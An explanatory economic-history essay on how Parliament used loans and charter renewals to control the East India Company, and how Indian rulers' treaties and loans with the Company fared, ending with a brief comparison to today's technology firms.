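The East India Company, like the Bank of England, had lent the government millions of pounds. After 1757 it also had a growing army and a large territory five months' sail from London. Parliament still took away the Company's independence, its trade and finally its empire between 1773 and 1858, and the Company never used its soldiers to resist.

### What the Company needed in London

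Robert Clive, who had won the Battle of Plassey for the Company, told Parliament in 1769 that the Company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain together, and had 20 million subjects, an income of £5 million to £6 million a year and 50,000 soldiers. Clive was probably exaggerating. Srivastava, in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, puts the number of Bengalis the Company taxed at 10 million, though even that was twice England's population. Common Dreams, citing the historian William Dalrymple, reports that the Company's army had more than 200,000 men at its peak, twice as many as Britain's.

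The Company's business still depended on London. It sold its Asian goods there at auction, so its stock sat in London warehouses, where customs officers could reach it. It raised capital from shareholders in Europe and covered short-term needs by borrowing, much of it from the Bank of England. Its monopoly was valuable only because English officials and courts would act against other English traders who sailed to Asia. After 1688 some courts ruled against monopolies that rested on a royal grant alone. *Parting Companies* argues that these rulings did not end the monopolies. The trading companies could still sue interlopers (unlicensed traders) for damages, make suspected ones post costly bonds before they left England, and involve them in expensive customs proceedings.

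### The charter as a hostage

The charter worked like a hostage in Williamson's sense, because losing it would have hurt the Company badly. But Williamson advised choosing a hostage that nobody else wants, and many English merchants wanted this one. A king could take the monopoly from the Company and sell it to a rival. This raised the chance of losing the hostage despite good behaviour (e in the earlier formula), and so gave the Company less reason to behave.

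The threat not to renew a charter also grows stronger as the charter nears expiry. If the monopoly is worth 10 a year, each charter lasts 20 years and the discount factor is 0.9, then the next charter is worth about 71 to the Company a year before the current one expires. Just after a renewal, the next charter is 20 years away and worth only about 10. For much of the term, the state therefore needs another source of pressure, such as the Company's need for money.

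### What the monopoly cost

English kings often broke the East India Company's monopoly in its early years. *'There can be no Partnership with the King'* (Bogart 2015) traces how they did so and what the Company paid them to stop. Elizabeth I's charter promised 15 years without competition, but James I licensed a rival voyage after four. In 1609 he granted the Company a permanent monopoly, which he could revoke if he judged it unprofitable to the crown or the realm. In 1617, as King of Scotland, he chartered a Scottish East India Company, which the English company and another trading company had to buy out.

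Charles I licensed a syndicate led by the merchant William Courteen in 1635 and later invested in it. When Courteen's men seized several Indian ships, governments in India blamed the Company, seized its goods and imprisoned its agents. James I and Charles I had also both offered to become shareholders in the Company. It refused James in 1624, arguing that there could be no partnership with a king because the whole business would end up his.

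| Date | What the Company gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1641 | Pepper worth £63,283, which Charles I took on credit | The Company recovered about half of the money. |
| 1655–59 | Loans of £65,000 to the governments that ruled after Charles's execution | It got a new charter in 1657, but the restored monarchy cancelled both debts. |
| 1676–78 | Loans of £150,000 to Charles II | He confirmed its privileges and stopped a lawsuit over captured ships. |
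| 1681–88 | About £10,000 to the king every New Year | Charles II rejected a rival company that had raised £1 million. |
| 1708 | An interest-free loan of £1.2 million | A merger with its main rival took effect in 1709. |
| 1730 | A payment of £200,000 | Parliament extended the monopoly to at least 1769. |
| 1744 | A loan of £1 million | Parliament extended it to at least 1783. |

The worst breach came after the Glorious Revolution. The new king, William III, raised the Company's customs duties, and the House of Commons resolved that all English subjects could trade with Asia unless an act of Parliament forbade it. In 1695 a Commons inquiry heard that the Company had spent as much as £200,000 trying to win over the king and members of Parliament.

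The money did not save the Company's monopoly. William needed to pay for his war with France, and the Company offered to lend him £500,000 at 4 per cent. A rival syndicate offered £2 million at 8 per cent, which would cost the government £160,000 a year in interest instead of £20,000 but bring in four times as much cash. In 1698 Parliament authorised the rival as the New East India Company and gave the old one until September 1701 to stop trading. The old company's shares, which had once reached 95 per cent of the price of Dutch East India Company shares, had fallen to 11 per cent by 1697.

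The old company survived because politics changed again in 1701, when its opponents lost seats in the Commons and several of its own men won seats. It used their support to negotiate the merger.

Bogart explains this history with a model in which the Company and a rival each offer the ruler a bribe. The ruler also has a reason to keep the charter, since breaking it would violate the law and lose him the Company's political support. A poor ruler is easier to tempt. If the rival offers 40 and the Company 20, a king with other income of 20 would have 60 by breaking the charter and 40 by keeping it. A king with other income of 380 would have 420 or 400, and the extra 20 may matter too little to him to justify the breach and the lost support. The Company can raise its offer, but it won't invest in more ships if it expects to pay more in bribes than the ships would earn in profit.

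To test the model, Bogart measured how fast the Company's shipping tonnage grew between 1601 and 1795. Growth fell when a new Lord Chancellor took office, when Britain was at war in Europe or America, and when the Company's fleet was large relative to the government's tax revenue. War might have kept ships at home for other reasons, such as the danger of capture, so the changes of Lord Chancellor are better evidence for the model. The effect remains when Bogart counts only changes caused by death or illness, and he finds no such pattern in the Dutch company's shipping. After 1689 new Lord Chancellors had little effect, while elections that changed the majority party mattered more.

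### The government's debt to the Company

The company that lent the government £2 million in 1698 gained some protection, because Parliament could end its privileges only by giving three years' notice and repaying the loan. The merged company inherited this arrangement, and after the loan of 1708 the government owed it £3.2 million. The company depended on Parliament for its monopoly, but Parliament could not withdraw the monopoly without first finding more than £3 million, which was very hard in wartime.

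A loan protects the lender in this way only if the borrower honours its debts. The loans of the 1650s gave the Company no protection once the monarchy returned. By 1709 Parliament had much more reason to pay its long-term lenders.

A rival could still offer to take over the debt. In 1730 merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool proposed to repay the government's debt to the Company and lend the government the same sum at a lower rate. In return they wanted a new company that would license anyone to trade with India for a fee. The Company kept its monopoly with help from the prime minister, Robert Walpole, and by paying £200,000.

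Even so, Parliament never chartered another rival after the merger. In the formula, e had fallen. The Company could now expect to keep its monopoly if it satisfied Parliament, which made the threat of losing it more effective.

### How the Company held its own servants

The Company had a similar problem with its employees, whom it called servants. They handled its money thousands of miles from London, and a dishonest one could profit for years before the directors acted on a complaint.

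The Company first tried to bind its servants with oaths and bonds. Edward Barlow, a ship's officer, wrote that in 1682 it made men swear not to trade in the goods it dealt in and give bonds of £500 or £1,000. He left it to their consciences to judge how well they had kept the oath. *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu 2005) finds that bonds and salaries served little purpose. The contracts worked because the Company let its servants trade privately, using its resources, and could dismiss them.

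An invented example compares a bond with private trade as deterrents to theft. A Company servant earns a salary of 20 a year and has the chance to steal 1,000. Many Europeans in Asia died young, so his discount factor is only 0.8, and his future salary is worth 80 to him. Even with a bond of 500, he has only 580 to lose, so he steals. If he also makes 300 a year from private trade that he could not carry on without the Company, dismissal would cost him 1,280, so he stays honest even without a bond.

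*Job design and the benefits of private trade* (2004) adds that giving such agents discretion can keep out people of low ability. A bad trader gains little from permission to trade privately, so a job that pays mostly through that permission is unlikely to attract him.

Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, take a less favourable view of private trade, based on the conduct of the Company's ship captains. Many captains stayed in Asia to trade for themselves when they should have sailed home. The Company leased its ships and paid extra when they returned late, and these charges may have reached 36 per cent of a season's profits. But it could not easily dismiss a bad captain, because the shipowners controlled and sold the captaincies. It did not fully reform this system until the 1780s. Hejeebu's explanation therefore seems to apply best where the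 Company controlled the job itself, as it did in Bengal, where it dismissed the entire council in 1732.

After the battle of Plassey, dismissal was a much weaker threat, because a Company servant who could get rich in a year or two and then go home had little reason to care about keeping his post. Clive received £234,000 from the new ruler of Bengal, more than any servant could hope to make in a lifetime of ordinary trade. Parliament investigated his fortune but cleared him in 1773. From 1786 the governor-general, Charles Cornwallis, banned revenue officials from private trade and paid them large salaries instead.

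### The Dutch company

The Dutch East India Company, also covered in Phillips and Sharman's history of company-states, *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), had forts, fleets and territory in Asia long before the English company ruled Bengal. It refused to give its employees a share of the trade between Asian ports. According to Erikson and Bearman, it tried to control them from a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. But officials there siphoned off profits and protected the business they already had, so the company failed to develop direct trade with China.

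The Dutch company's relations with its state were much calmer. Its directors came largely from the merchant families who governed the Dutch cities, and between 1660 and 1709 it had none of the English company's trouble over its charter. Because of these close ties, nobody outside the company was well placed to force reforms when it began losing money. A revolutionary government took over the nearly bankrupt company in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799.

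### The Company runs out of money

When the Company gained the right to tax Bengal in 1765, its shareholders expected enormous profits and demanded higher dividends. The government wanted a share too. In 1767 it capped the dividend at 10 per cent and required the Company to pay £400,000 a year for two years. An act of 1769 extended the payments for five more years, provided the dividend stayed above 6 per cent.

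This bargain avoided the question of who owned Bengal. The Earl of Chatham, whose ministry was in office, held that Bengal belonged to the Crown. The directors accepted that the state could tax their trading profits but denied that it had any right to the land revenue, which the Mughal emperor had granted to the Company. They saw the payment as the price of leaving the question unsettled.

By 1772 the Company owed the government £1 million in unpaid taxes. Its wars and employees' corruption had cost it heavily, smugglers had taken much of its American tea market, and a famine had killed at least a million people in Bengal. The Bank of England would lend it only part of what it asked for. The Company turned to the prime minister, Lord North, who proposed a £1.5 million rescue on condition that Parliament gained more control over the government of India.

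The directors protested. In 1698 they had objected to the New Company in the name of their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". Srivastava found in their records that they now spoke only of rights. They called these rights sacred and said they would rather refuse the money than accept North's terms. They objected most to losing control of appointments, since they could not supervise Bengal from London.

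The Company could not pay its debts without Parliament's help. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million, capped its dividend at 6 per cent until it repaid the loan, and passed the Regulating Act. North gave way on some points. He left the ownership of Bengal undecided and did not touch the Company's monopoly, which he saw as the main way of bringing India's wealth to Britain.

Srivastava argues that the Company's belief in its own sovereignty, and not only its misgovernment, helped provoke Parliament's new laws. She counted how often the directors discussed the Company's sovereign rights between 1750 and 1775 and found the most discussion in 1773, though Parliament's bill could equally have provoked that discussion. The directors had written ambitiously about ruling in India since the 1680s, but Parliament acted when the Company needed money.

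### The acts from 1773 to 1858

| Year | What the Company needed | What Parliament changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | A loan of £1.4 million | Named a governor-general and council for Bengal, set up a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India |
| 1784 | Loans and help with taxes it could not pay | Created a board of six commissioners who could overrule the directors on government, war and revenue, and forbade wars of conquest |
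| 1813 | A new 20-year charter | Opened trade with India to other British merchants, left the Company its monopoly of tea and the China trade, and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over its territory |
| 1833 | Another 20 years as ruler of India | Ended its trade altogether |
| 1853 | A further renewal | Set no end date, and let the Crown appoint a third of a smaller board of directors |
| 1858 | Nothing that Parliament would grant | Transferred its territory, powers and army to the Crown |

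The act of 1773 did not work well. The governor-general, Warren Hastings, had one vote on a council of five, and three members newly arrived from England regularly outvoted him. Ministers could read the Company's letters but had no effective way to give it orders.

In 1783 another government proposed to put the whole Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The directors warned that the commissioners would seize their property and carry on trade at their risk without their consent. The bill passed the Commons, but George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected it, and he dismissed the government. William Pitt's act of 1784 was easier for the Company to accept because it left the directors in charge of trade and most appointments. It also stopped the shareholders from overturning decisions that its commissioners had approved.

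The Company kept fighting wars after the ban on conquest, including against Mysore, in southern India, from 1789 to 1792 and again in 1798–99. Ministers in London supported some of these wars, especially those against allies of France, so not all of them were acts of disobedience.

In 1833 Parliament effectively bought out the shareholders. They gave up the Company's commercial property in return for a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year, about £630,000, paid from Indian taxes. Parliament could redeem the shares after 40 years at twice their face value. The shareholders' income no longer depended on the Company's trade, so they had much less reason to fight for its powers.

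Parliament abolished the Company as a government after a rebellion by the Company's Indian soldiers spread across northern India in 1857. The Company had petitioned Parliament against the abolition without success. What remained of the Company did little more than pay dividends until Parliament redeemed the shares and dissolved it in 1874.

### The trial of Warren Hastings

Parliament found it easier to change the Company than to control Hastings, who governed Bengal. Hastings had imprisoned the raja of Benares, and in 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove him. They agreed in August, but by October he was doing better in a war against the Marathas, a powerful group of Indian states, and the Company reversed the decision.

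Hastings was also good at interpreting his instructions to allow what he wanted to do. The directors had told him to stay out of disputes between the "Country Powers", meaning the Indian states. In 1784 he justified interfering in a conflict at Delhi by arguing that the Mughal emperor was not a Country Power. He wrote that a power had to be permanent, and that the emperor's was like a bubble that the slightest opposition might burst.

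Warren Hastings resigned and left India in February 1785. Once he was in England, Parliament could put him on trial. Edmund Burke led the case against him, and the House of Commons impeached him, prosecuting him before the House of Lords. The trial opened in February 1788 and lasted seven years. At first it drew so much public interest that tickets sold for as much as £50.

Much of the argument was about where Hastings's authority came from. He had written that the Company's rights over Benares came from the law and custom of the Mughal empire, not from any act of Parliament. Burke replied that the Company was a subordinate sovereign, supreme over the people it governed but answerable to the state that had sent it. He argued that no government had ever delegated absolute power, and that Hastings was claiming the power of the sovereign now calling him to account.

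The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. Burke had expected the acquittal and blamed it on corruption and the Company's connections in Parliament. Hastings's defence had cost him more than £70,000, but the Company helped him with a pension of £4,000 a year and an interest-free loan. Later governors knew that they too might be tried for their conduct, but only after they had left India, and that the Company might help pay for their defence.

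### Home assets and bought influence

Parliament may have succeeded because the Company's most important assets were in London. The Company could have refused to obey in India, but it would then have lost its market, its shareholders and its credit. Most of its officers and officials hoped to retire to Britain, so their families and future were also within Parliament's reach. The American colonists, who rebelled in the same period, by contrast had their homes and property in America. Parliament understood this in the early nineteenth century. Srivastava quotes one complaint that the Company would have endangered the state itself if its wealth had not been so far away.

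The other explanation stresses how long Parliament took. It created a board to overrule the directors 19 years after the Company began taxing Bengal, and ended Company rule 74 years after that. Dalrymple attributes much of this delay to influence. According to Common Dreams, he estimates that about 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned Company shares, that more than a fifth of the Company's directors sat in Parliament at some point, and that around one member in 20 sat on its board. The last figure can't describe any single moment in the eighteenth century, because one in 20 of the Commons' 558 members would be 28, and the board had only 24 directors.

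The Company's friends used their influence to soften the act of 1773 and help defeat the bill of 1783. But many members of Parliament also had reasons of public interest to leave the Company alone. It paid large customs duties and brought Indian wealth to Britain, and nobody was sure that ministers would govern Bengal better. The famine of 1769–70 did not change this, because its victims could not vote in British elections.

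The location of the Company's assets best explains why Parliament could win, while influence and shared profits explain much of the delay. Parliament could probably have acted earlier, since the Company accepted the terms of 1773 after saying it would refuse them. It is much less certain that Parliament could have made the Company's servants govern India well. Although it could close a monopoly in London, it depended on the people it was trying to control for information about what happened in Bengal's villages.

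### Dalrymple's comparison with technology companies

In a 2026 *New York Times* article, Dalrymple compared the Company with today's large American technology companies. As Common Dreams reports, he argued that the technology companies are gaining similar unchecked power and that the Company's end proves that "states can master corporations", even ones with armies. He thought governments still have the means to do so but lack the nerve.

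The political influence is a fair parallel. Common Dreams cites a count by the journalist David Moore, who found that campaign groups working for crypto, AI and pro-Israel donors had spent more than $180 million on the 2026 midterm elections, though only part of that came from technology. Dalrymple notes that in June 2025 the US Army made senior executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit. He thinks this gives them one advantage over the Company's directors, a position inside the federal government. But the commissions also place them under military authority, and none of their companies has its own army.

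These firms look easier to control than the Company was, at least on the test that mattered most in its case. Their headquarters, senior staff and much of their property are in the United States, where courts and police can reach them within hours. They have no distant territory to tax if the government cuts off their income at home.

They are also harder to control because they need less from the government. Parliament usually moved against the Company when the Company needed a loan or a new charter, and could make reform a condition of its help. An ordinary American company has no charter that expires every 20 years, and a profitable one may never need a rescue. A government can still sue it, regulate it or break it up, but must do so without a renewal date or an unpaid tax bill to force the company to negotiate. The Company's history therefore only partly supports Dalrymple's complaint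 about nerve, since Parliament was boldest when the Company was asking for something.

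## How Indian rulers' bargains with the Company fared

Parliament could hold the East India Company to its bargains because the Company's warehouses, shareholders and charter were in London. In the seventeenth century Indian rulers had similar leverage, since the Company's trade depended on buildings, goods and staff that their soldiers could seize. By the 1760s the Company's army could beat theirs, yet they went on making agreements with it. Davis (2022), in *Empire in Equity*, quotes a Company official who complained that a governor-general was "firing off treaties at every man like a blunderbuss".

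### Why growing strength spoils a promise

The political scientist James Fearon analysed the underlying problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A party that expects to grow stronger can promise to keep today's terms, but once it is stronger it can insist on better ones. The other party can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage, even though war destroys wealth that both could have shared.

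Suppose a ruler and a company share a province that yields 100 a year. If they fight, each side spends 50 on the war and the winner takes all the income forever, which is worth 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.9. The ruler has an 80 per cent chance of winning this year, so fighting now is worth 750 to him and 150 to the company. But the company is hiring soldiers, so from next year his chance of winning will be only 30 per cent.

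The ruler and the company would both do better if the company paid him 80 a year for ever, which would be worth 800 to him and leave the company 200. But from next year he could expect only 250 from a war, the equivalent of 25 a year, and the company will have no reason to pay him more than that. Even if he took all of this year's income, peace would be worth only 100 + 0.9 × 250 = 325 to him, so he attacks at once.

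Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several causes of war that seem different work this way, and that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. If the ruler's chance of winning fell only to 78 per cent and stayed there, peace could be worth 757 to him, and he would have no reason to attack.

Fearon also pointed out that a concession can itself shift the balance of power. A ruler who let the Company fortify a port or collect a district's taxes gave it the means to demand more next time.

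### How the Mughals held the Company

In 1652 the Company obtained the right to trade in Bengal without paying customs duty, in return for 3,000 rupees a year. The Mughal governor, Shaista Khan, later charged it 3.5 per cent duty anyway, and his officials extorted large sums from its agents. The Mughals were the stronger party at the time, so they were the first to break their promises.

The Company went to war over this in 1686. It was stronger at sea and captured Mughal merchant ships, but the empire was far stronger on land. According to Aitchison's *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds*, a compilation for British officials, the emperor Aurangzeb ordered the English out of his dominions, and losing its trading posts nearly ruined the Company. In 1690 it apologised, paid a fine of 150,000 rupees and got its trading rights back. Aurangzeb also stood to gain from the settlement,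 because English merchants paid for Indian goods in silver and English ships could do a lot of damage to Indian ones.

Five years later the English pirate Henry Every captured the *Ganj-i-Sawai*, one of the emperor's ships, which was carrying pilgrims home from Mecca. The Company had nothing to do with Every, but he was out of the emperor's reach, so Mughal officials locked up the Company's staff at Surat, the main port of western India, for months and stopped their trade. The officials released the staff after the Company promised to protect the pilgrim ships. In London, the government and the Company offered rewards for Every's capture. He escaped, but a court convicted several of his crew, and five were hanged in 1696.

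The empire could thus use the Company's trading posts as hostages, even to make the Company answer for Englishmen it did not control. This worked only as long as the empire was stronger on land.

By Fearon's reasoning, Aurangzeb should perhaps have kept the English out for good in 1690. But nobody could have foreseen how strong they would become, and the shift in power took almost seventy years. Much of it came from the break-up of the empire. After Aurangzeb died in 1707, provincial governors called nawabs became hereditary rulers in practice, and each had to deal with the Company alone. The Company already had a secure base in Bengal, because in 1698 Aurangzeb's grandson had let it buy the rights to Calcutta and two neighbouring settlements.

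### The treaty of February 1757

In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured Calcutta. The Company had been strengthening its defences without his permission and had refused to hand over a finance official he wanted. His attack resembles the early strike in Fearon's argument, although he was probably more concerned with the Company's disobedience than with the future balance of power.

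Clive and Admiral Charles Watson retook Calcutta in January 1757 with a force from Madras, then surprised and defeated the nawab's army on 4 February. The nawab still had many more soldiers than they did, but after this defeat he offered terms. The treaty of 9 February let the Company fortify the town, mint coins there and move its goods through Bengal without paying duty. The nawab also agreed to give back what he had taken. In return, the Company promised never to oppress anyone without cause or shelter people who had accounts to settle with his government. Three days later, Clive swore before God to treat the nawab's enemies as enemies of the English.

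The English promised peace only as long as the nawab kept the treaty, and no outsider could judge whether he had. In March Clive attacked the French settlement at Chandernagore, inside the nawab's territory, because Britain and France were at war. The nawab sent the French arms and money. Each side could therefore say the other had broken the treaty first.

Several of the nawab's chief officers were by then plotting to depose him, and the English joined them. The plotters' candidate for the throne was Mir Jafar, who had sealed the February treaty as one of the nawab's principal men. He promised 10 million rupees to the Company and 7.7 million to the people of Calcutta, as well as land south of the town. Siraj ud-Daulah's treaty had let him decide what compensation for lost goods was just. Mir Jafar had outbid him, as the New East India Company outbid the old one in 1698. The English defeated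 Siraj ud-Daulah at Plassey on 23 June, 134 days after he signed the treaty.

### Bengal after Plassey

The Company promised to help Mir Jafar to the utmost against all his enemies. It was now much stronger than he was, and he soon looked for a counterweight. In 1759 the Dutch sent seven ships from Batavia with his secret encouragement. Clive frightened Mir Jafar into ordering the Dutch to leave, then used the order as his authority to attack them by land and water, and captured every ship.

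Mir Jafar could not keep up his payments, and in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it three districts. The Company then quarrelled with him over its employees' claim to trade without paying duty, drove him out and restored Mir Jafar in 1763. When Mir Jafar died in 1765, the Company took over the defence of Bengal from his son, and later that year the taxes as well. The nawabs kept their title and lived on an allowance.

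| Year | Nawab | Yearly allowance in rupees |
|---|---|---|
| 1765 | Najm ud-Daula | 5,386,131 |
| 1766 | Saif ud-Daula, aged 16 | 4,186,131 |
| 1770 | Mubarak ud-Daula | 3,181,991 |
| 1772 | Mubarak ud-Daula | 1,600,000 |

The first two cuts came in new treaties, each made when a nawab had died and his successor needed the Company's recognition. The Company made the third cut only two years after the 1770 treaty, while the same nawab was still alive. By then he had no army, no tax revenue and nobody else to turn to. Aitchison's edition of 1876 shows that the government was still paying the 1.6 million a century later. The nawabs had no more power to enforce this figure than the higher ones, so the government most likely kept paying because the sum had become too small, compared with Bengal's revenue, to be worth another quarrel.

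### The emperor's 2.6 million rupees

In August 1765 the emperor Shah Alam II granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, and the Company guaranteed him 2.6 million rupees a year from them. The Company was by far the stronger military power. Shah Alam had recently been on the losing side of a war with it and was living under its protection at Allahabad. Another treaty that month gave him Allahabad and the nearby district of Kora, in the words of eCampusOntario's *Treaty Text*, "for the support of his dignity and expences".

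Like a lender who hands over the money first, the emperor gave the Company a permanent grant in return for a promise of yearly payments. He could revoke the grant on paper, but he could not collect the taxes himself or send anyone else to do it.

The Company made its promised payments to the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II for several years. In 1771 he left Allahabad for Delhi, his capital, with the help of the Marathas, the Company's main rivals in northern India. Hastings became governor of Bengal the next year and stopped the payments, arguing that the money would now go to the Marathas. He also needed to save money because the Company was close to bankruptcy. In 1773 he sold Kora and Allahabad to the ruler of Awadh for 5 million rupees.

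At a discount factor of 0.9, ending a payment of 2.6 million a year was worth 26 million to the Company, and the emperor could not threaten it with a loss nearly that large. He could offer only his name, which still had authority in India. The Company kept using it without paying, and struck coins in the name of Shah Alam until 1835, long after his death.

His move to Delhi gave Hastings a justification, as the French had given Clive one in 1757. A weak ruler would naturally look for another strong ally, but the Company treated any approach to one as a betrayal. A ruler who tried to make the Company's promises more secure this way therefore risked losing them.

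### The ruler who sued in London

Muhammad Ali, nawab of the Carnatic in south-east India, won his throne with the Company's help against a French-backed rival. He borrowed heavily from the Company and its officials to pay for his wars, and gave his creditors rights to his taxes as security. By 1766 almost every European in Madras was either one of his creditors or acting for one.

His debts may have protected him at first. According to recent research that Davis cites, they put him in a strong position because his creditors needed him to stay in power and collect taxes. He extended his control over his territory until 1776. Mexico and Argentina were in much the same position two centuries later, when banks had lent them too much to walk away. But unlike those banks, a creditor with an army can collect the taxes itself.

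In 1781, during a war with the neighbouring state of Mysore, the nawab Muhammad Ali assigned his revenues to the Company for as long as the war lasted. When peace came in 1784, the governor of Madras did not want to give them back. Later agreements failed to settle the dispute, and the nawab's lawyers sued the Company in the Court of Chancery in London. They said that the Company had already collected more than he owed, and asked for an account and the return of any surplus.

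The nawab of the Carnatic sued the East India Company as an ordinary debtor with a complaint against an English corporation. The Company replied that they had dealt with each other as sovereigns, over matters of peace and war. In 1791 the Lord Chancellor, Edward Thurlow, let the case continue because the Company's pleadings did not establish this. The Company then submitted its later agreements with the nawab, and in January 1793 the court dismissed the claim. The judges in *Nabob of The Carnatic v East India Company* held that the Company had made the treaty "not as subjects, but as a neighbouring independent state", so no ordinary court could enforce it.

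Parliament could thus regulate the Company as a subject, even though the Company counted as a sovereign when an Indian ruler tried to sue it. Its lawyers argued that the nawab should take his complaint to the board that Parliament had created in 1784 to supervise the Company. But the nawab had no vote or seat in Parliament, and although he had spent freely to win its members' favour, they did nothing with the petition he sent them in 1792. He died in 1795, before the House of Lords could hear his appeal. In 1801 the Company forced his successor to hand over the government of the whole Carnatic.

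Unlike Muhammad Ali, Clive could cause the Company trouble in Britain, and he did much better with a claim that also rested on an Indian ruler's grant. Mir Jafar had given him the rent that the Company owed for its land around Calcutta, about 300,000 rupees a year. When the Company refused to pay it in 1763, Thurlow, then a rising lawyer, advised that the Court of Chancery had no power over the matter. Clive obtained the opposite advice from two former attorneys general. The Company feared it would lose in court and look bad in public, so it agreed to pay him for ten years.

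### Why Awadh lasted longer

Awadh, a large and rich state north-west of Bengal, kept its own ruler for 91 years after its first treaty with the Company. The Company had defeated Awadh in the war of 1764, and Awadh never matched it militarily again. Basu (1943), in *Oudh and the East India Company, 1785-1801*, explains that the Company first valued Awadh as a strong buffer against the Marathas, and later as a source of income. The Company also recruited many of its soldiers there.

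The terms got steadily worse for the nawabs. They paid for Company troops to defend them, and by 1798 the charge was £760,000 a year. In 1801 the governor-general, Lord Wellesley, made the nawab give up about half his territory in place of the payment. That land yielded £1.35 million a year, nearly twice the charge. In return, the Company guaranteed his possession of the rest.

This guarantee held for 55 years, until Awadh was no longer useful as a buffer. The Company had broken the Marathas' power in 1818 and annexed the Punjab in 1849, so Awadh no longer stood between it and any dangerous enemy. Awadh's army had also decayed, as the genealogical site Royal Ark notes, and its government had fallen into debt. In February 1856 the Company annexed Awadh, citing misgovernment.

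Wajid Ali Shah, the king of Awadh, refused to sign a treaty giving up his kingdom. He had reason to think the Company had promised him milder terms. Under a treaty of 1837, the Company could send officers to run Awadh if it was badly governed, but should eventually return it. The directors in London had rejected that treaty, but the governor-general at the time never made this clear to the king's predecessor.

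The Company may have misjudged the consequences of annexing Awadh. Many of the soldiers who rebelled the next year came from Awadh, which became one of the main centres of the revolt. If the Company had foreseen this, it might well have kept the treaty.

### Loans that outlived the kingdom

While the Company was taking land from Awadh, the royal family was lending it money. According to Business Standard's *A Rs 1.01 link to Awadh royalty*, the historian John Pemble estimates that Awadh's rulers lent it 48 million rupees between 1814 and 1842. The Company needed the money for its wars. Pemble thinks the rulers lent willingly because it bought them peace, while others say the Company forced some of the loans. The loans did not stop the Company from later annexing Awadh.

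Some of these bargains had unusual terms. Lorimer's *Gazetteer of the Persian Gulf* (1915) describes a loan of 10 million rupees that the king made to the Company in 1825, during its war in Burma. The Company was never to repay the principal, but was to pay 5 per cent interest for ever to the people and for the purposes that the king named.

The treaty, printed in Qatar Digital Library's *Coll 17/3 'Iraq. Oudh Bequest'* (1935), divides the monthly interest of about 41,667 rupees. The king's minister and his family received 25,000, which would pass to their heirs. Most of the rest went to women of the royal household. When they died, at least two thirds of their shares would go to Najaf and Karbala, the Shia shrine cities in what is now Iraq.

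The king's successors could not take the loan back or touch the interest. The Company also promised to protect the pensioners' houses and gardens from "the hands of the sovereigns and their enemies". A new king often disliked his predecessor's wives and ministers, and could take anything they kept in Lucknow, the capital. The Company was stronger than any future king, so the family used it to protect their wealth from him, much as Venezuela's bondholders used a vault in New York to protect theirs from the government.

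Bahu Begam, the mother of the nawab Asaf ud-Daula, used the Company this way despite having good reason to distrust it. She had lasting claims to the dynasty's wealth, according to the historian Abbott. In 1775 the Company's representative guaranteed that her son would make no further demands on her. In 1782 Hastings supported the seizure of her treasure, which went towards her son's debts to the Company. Parliament made this one of the main charges at Hastings's trial. Yet before she died in 1815, she entrusted a fortune to the Company to provide pensions for her relatives and dependants.

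The Company did pay, and so did the British government after it. In 1841 another king lent 1.2 million rupees so that his relative Malka Jahan would receive 5,000 rupees a month. The Privy Council's *Mirza And Anr v. Mariam Begum And Anr. And Wazir Begum* (1889) records that she received it until she died in July 1881, 25 years after the annexation. Her grandchildren then disputed how to divide the pension. The Iraqi shrine cities received more than 6 million rupees in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to *Money, Religion, and Politics* (2001), and officials were still arranging those payments in the 1930s.

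The BBC's *A legacy worth millions* reports that about 1,200 people in Lucknow still collect the pensions. After independence, Indian officials put about 3 million rupees of Bahu Begam's money in a bank, and the pensions come from the interest on the 2.6 million now there. The historian Roshan Taqui puts her original loans at 40 million, which looks high compared with Pemble's figure for all of Awadh's rulers over 28 years.

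The pensions are worth very little, however. The rate is still 4 per cent, and heirs split each pension when its holder dies. Interest at that rate on 2.6 million rupees would give each of the 1,200 pensioners about 7 rupees a month. Faiyaz Ali Khan, who is 90, receives 9.70 rupees a month, and his family spends 500 on petrol to collect it. The Company originally paid in silver coins, and one pensioner plans to sue for their present value. The government still pays the rupees it promised, but inflation has removed almost all their value.

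### The bankers nobody paid

In 1794 and 1795 two Indian bankers, Dwarka Das and Manohar Das, lent the nawab of Awadh 846,700 rupees at 2 to 3 per cent a month. Their heirs later said that he needed the money to pay what he owed the Company. In 1796 he paid all the Europeans on a list of his creditors, while many Indian creditors accepted part of what they were owed. Dwarka Das's agent refused a partial payment and got nothing.

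For decades British officials agreed that the bankers were in the right. Wellesley wrote that justice entitled them to the full amount. In 1832 the ministers' board in London ordered the Company to press the king of Awadh to pay, but the Company's directors refused to send the letter. When the Company annexed Awadh, ministers in London told Parliament they would honour the kingdom's genuine debts. A commission reported in 1867 that the nawab had owed one firm 569,127 rupees, but added that Awadh's government had repudiated the debt.

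The heirs sued, and lost in *Doss v. Secretary of State for India in Council* (1875). The judge, Richard Malins, reasoned that nobody could have forced the king to pay, so nobody could force the British government to pay after it took his kingdom. He also held that no court could review the annexation. The 1858 act that ended Company rule had passed on the Company's obligations unchanged, so a moral obligation did not become a legal one. He said he hoped the government might still pay out of compassion.

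### What kept the pensions going

The bankers' loan and the pension loans both came from Awadh, and in both cases the lender had already handed over the money. The clearest difference is that the Company itself had borrowed the pension money. The king's 1.2 million rupees in 1841 went into a government loan open to other investors at the same 5 per cent. The Company paid for its wars with loans like this, and its other creditors would have noticed if it had stopped paying one group of lenders. The bankers had lent to the nawab, so investors could not judge the Company's own debts by whether the bankers were repaid.

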